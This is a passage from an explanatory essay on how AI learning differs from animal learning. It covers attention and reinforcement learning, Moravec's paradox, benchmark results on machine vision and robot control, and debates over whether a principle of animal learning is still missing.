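and receives the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_j v_j$. Take "it" in "The dog chased the ball until it got tired." If the query for "it" matches the key for "dog" with a score of 2 and the key for "ball" with a score of 0, and we ignore the other words, "dog" gets a weight of 0.88 and "ball" 0.12. Nobody writes a rule about pronouns. Training finds queries and keys that help predict the next word.

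An AI system's reinforcement learning can be simpler than the brain's. DeepSeek's R1 model, described in 2025, was trained by trying each problem several times and comparing each attempt's reward with the average. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one attempt in four is right, the average is 0.25. Training then strengthens the right attempt in proportion to 0.75 and weakens each wrong one in proportion to 0.25, before rescaling. Like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this method subtracts an expected reward from the actual one, but it isn't temporal-difference learning because it makes no predictions from moment to moment.

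| Part | Where the idea came from |
|---|---|
| Simple units with adjustable connections | Biology: simplified models of neurons |
| Backpropagation | Mathematics: the chain rule and control theory |
| Predicting the next word | Mathematics: Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s |
| Attention | Engineering: programs that translated languages, in 2014 |
| Reinforcement learning | Psychology: experiments on animals, along with game-playing programs |

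Transformers also lack the internal loops that Barron and colleagues found in insect brains. Signals pass through the layers once for each new word, though the model then reads the word it has just written, which creates a kind of loop. Transformers do have something like associative memory, but it is called attention. In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention performs the same calculation as one update of a modernized Hopfield network, a type of associative memory.

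### What success without a feature proves

In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

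A single system that works without a feature is enough to show that the feature isn't necessary, just as one aircraft showed that flight doesn't require feathers. AI systems do research mathematics without spikes, dopamine, myelin or a body, so research mathematics doesn't require any of these. As with the discovery of backpropagation, observation selection doesn't weaken this evidence.

A working AI system can show that a particular biological mechanism is unnecessary, even if the system still needs something that performs the same function. A transformer doesn't need the error signals in mouse dendrites, but it does need some way to get corrections to the right connections. This reasoning also applies only to abilities the system has shown. A proof about fluids is no evidence about whether a machine could learn to climb a tree without a better learning rule, and climbing trees is closer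 to what early brains were for.

### Brooks and Moravec on the oldest skills

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought AI researchers had started with the wrong problems. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he used the dates biologists then gave for the history of life. Single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, the forerunners of the great apes 18 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. By those dates, 97% of the time since the first vertebrates passed before anything like an ape appeared. Brooks concluded that moving around and sensing the world well enough to survive was the hard part, because it took evolution so long, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once those abilities are in place.

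Moravec had made a similar argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He described reasoning as a thin veneer over sensory and motor skills that had taken a billion years to evolve. He thought this explained why computers could already play good checkers but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox.

In *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s, Moravec expected machines to follow evolution's order. He compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates and expected reptile-like machines within about a decade, with more advanced generations to follow. Instead, language models were proving theorems before any robot could reliably load a dishwasher, so a machine can reason without first acquiring an animal's skills. An image from another Moravec essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, fits this result better. It compares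 calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, and adds that ripples are safer in a shallow pan. In the same way, a computer can calculate without the other abilities that underlie calculation in people.

The claim that old skills are the hard ones has held up better, but age alone doesn't explain which skills are hard. Habituation and simple associative learning are among the oldest things animals do, and a program can do either with a few numbers. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024), then at the research group Epoch AI, points out that communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. He proposes that a skill is hard to match if it is old and if being better at it strongly affected survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Communication was under little pressure to improve for most of its history,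 because being good at it helps little when nobody else is.

On this account, evolution spent part of that time improving eyes and legs that already worked, so engineers have to match very good versions. A hard step is different because the difficulty is in getting any working version at all.

Erdil's December 2024 forecast has held up well so far. He predicted that mathematical research and software engineering would be among the first jobs AI took over, and that car repair, plumbing and surgery would come later.

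### How well machines see

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and on close variants of the question, the average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

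This fits Moravec's paradox, but the effect is small. If the same 73% applies to a model that is right 97% of the time, the model makes about two visual mistakes per 100 questions. The researchers also looked for failures, building the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong and preferring those on which a mistake would look absurd. The exam therefore shows that odd gaps remain, but it is much weaker evidence of how well models see in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are also easy for people, finds consistent weaknesses too.

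People don't always outperform AI models at spatial judgments. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgments about where objects are in a scene. On questions about real images, such as which of two objects is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94% of the time and people 87%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, the model was right 86% of the time and people 71%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. People also did better than all the base models on simulated scenes. Still, judging distance is a very old skill, and a model that nobody designed around the visual system is at least competitive at it.

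Driverless cars combine sight with movement. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities, and the company has found that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They still make odd mistakes, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some of the cars had driven past stopped school buses. The cars have laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, and they only have to steer, brake and accelerate. They show that engineers can automate one demanding task that requires seeing and moving, but not that a machine can learn a new one as an animal does.

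### How well machines handle things

Controlling a robot's hands is harder for language models. Until recently, they could plan a robot's actions but needed a second program to carry them out. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic reported that frontier models could not control humanoid robots without a separate control program trained in advance. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could itself specify the exact positions that a robot's gripper should move to. In one demonstration, it used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, improving over five attempts. For a while, it ranked above specialized robot models on the RoboDojo test.

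GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were uneven. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 gives some early results in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). In a test by the company XDOF with real two-armed robots, covered by the Chinese outlet 量子位 in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid, with five practice episodes per task. Each model could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index.

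| Task | Model | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 虎嗅网 |
| Fit a round puzzle piece | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 | 虎嗅网 |
| 16 tasks with two real arms | GPT-6 Astra | 19.6% | 量子位 |
| The same, two months later | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% | 量子位 |
| Ten tasks with a simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 of 100 | Artificial Analysis |
| Put a dish in a simulated dishwasher | All models tested | 5 of 90 | Artificial Analysis |
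| Hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots | Top language model | About 1 in 10 | Playground |

Speed is as big a problem as accuracy. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision in one test and four hours to put a pen in a holder. A BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part, according to 虎嗅网. On the hardest RoboDojo tasks, each success took the top language model about 30 minutes and cost $115.

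Brooks and Moravec were therefore right about which skills would lag. The same family of models that scores near the maximum on a research mathematics test fails more than half the time at tasks involving towels, trays and string. But the lag is shrinking fast. Playground estimates that the leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed older one doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks since September 2026. The five-week figure is based on only three months of data, and Playground sells robot evaluations. Language models now hold the top two places in its index, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots.

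### Is a principle of animal learning still missing?

Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, thinks language models lack a kind of learning that animals have. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen. He said such a model has no goal in the world and doesn't register unexpected results of its actions, so it can't correct itself as it goes. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that start from human knowledge. Today's models already do some of this learning through reinforcement learning, but it normally stops before anyone uses the model. It would count against his view if a model that began with human text could then learn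 a new job from experience as well as any system built without that text.

LeCun, one of the people who found a version of backpropagation in the 1980s, thinks a machine needs a world model, a way of predicting what its actions will lead to. He thinks predicting words won't supply one, and neither will predicting every detail of a video, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. In a 2022 paper he proposed training networks to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on such ideas. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without much practice, while no robot could.

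The result of five dishes in 90 attempts supports LeCun's view for now. He would lose his best example if a language model could load an unfamiliar dishwasher as reliably as a child. Having people steer the same simulated robot would help show how many of the failures are due to its three-fingered hands.

Neither proposal requires an undiscovered rule for changing synapses. Sutton wants more reinforcement learning, continued throughout a system's life, and LeCun wants networks trained by gradients to predict something else. In 2023, Zador and more than 20 colleagues, including LeCun, looked to biology for the missing piece and called for a research program they named NeuroAI. They argued that animals' skill in dealing with the physical world took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and that studying brains would reveal how it works. They proposed an "embodied Turing test," in which an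 artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver does.

If a machine passed that test without any new ideas from neuroscience, the case for NeuroAI would be much weaker. No machine is close to passing, but the recent progress in robotics doesn't seem to have come from neuroscience. Brooks admired animals, but he had also warned against copying them too closely. He wrote in *Intelligence without reason* that evolution patches new designs together from old ones, and that many features of brains may therefore be leftovers that would be a distraction to imitate.

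Others expect present methods to be enough. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, relays a Fortune report that OpenAI disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers to its core research and applied groups because it believed robots no longer need a specialized model. The report cites an Nvidia study in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 74.8% of simulated handling tasks, compared with 51.0% for specialized robot models. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said in October 2026 that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and that the next generation of GPT might solve robotics outright.

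This view could also turn out to be wrong. If success on the hardest robot tasks stayed near one in ten for several years while developers kept adding data and computing power, that would be good evidence that something is missing. A model's slowness alone would be weaker evidence. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student, told Williams that GPT-6 Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot, but a smaller model of the same kind could fix both problems.

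The evidence so far favors the view that current methods can achieve a lot, because the skills that seemed most difficult are improving without a new learning principle. It is much less clear that these methods will produce a machine that learns a physical skill as quickly as a squirrel does.

### What models inherit from human text

Language models learn from text written by people, who have neurons, dopamine and a cortex. A critic could say that the models therefore depend on these things indirectly, even though they don't have them themselves.

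But AI systems have produced work that was not in any existing text, such as the proofs of autumn 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a test designed to be unfamiliar, in which a player must explore abstract environments and work out the goal and the rules. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each environment's rules as logic and made up its own shorthand for planning.

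A weaker form of the objection remains. People supplied the logic, definitions and methods behind the proofs, and working those out from nothing might take a learning algorithm that today's models lack. DeepMind's AlphaZero partly answers this objection. In 2017 it learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules, and beat the strongest existing programs. It used a neural network, gradient training and reinforcement learning, together with a search through possible moves. But games have exact rules and a clear winner, and people have made many discoveries in areas that have neither.

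The distinction may not matter much for engineers, because they already have the text. Even if human culture did depend on some extraordinarily lucky feature of the brain, that luck has already happened, and anyone can train a network on the results. But text can't pass on the brain's learning rule, since no author knows how their own synapses change. The models learn from text with backpropagation instead.

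The objection matters more for skills that people can't put into words. For example, little of what a hand does when it folds a shirt is written down. This suggests another explanation for Moravec's paradox, that robots may lag because there is little data to train them on, regardless of how old the skill is. Recognizing objects by sight is also ancient, but networks became good at it once they had 1.2 million labeled pictures.

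If physical skills are hard because evolution refined them over a long time, more recordings of robots should help only slowly, unless someone finds better algorithms. If they are hard because training data is scarce, targeted training should help quickly. Google researchers tried targeted training in 2023. They took a language model that could process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations, and the resulting system could control a robot arm directly.

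The latest models seem to fit the data explanation better. Playground found that a language model's skill with robots usually tracks its skill at writing code, but GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than expected from its coding scores. On Playground's scale, a gap that size multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground believes developers have begun training models specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this from public results. According to O'Shei, the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake has noted that robotics companies working on factory floors gather site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce.
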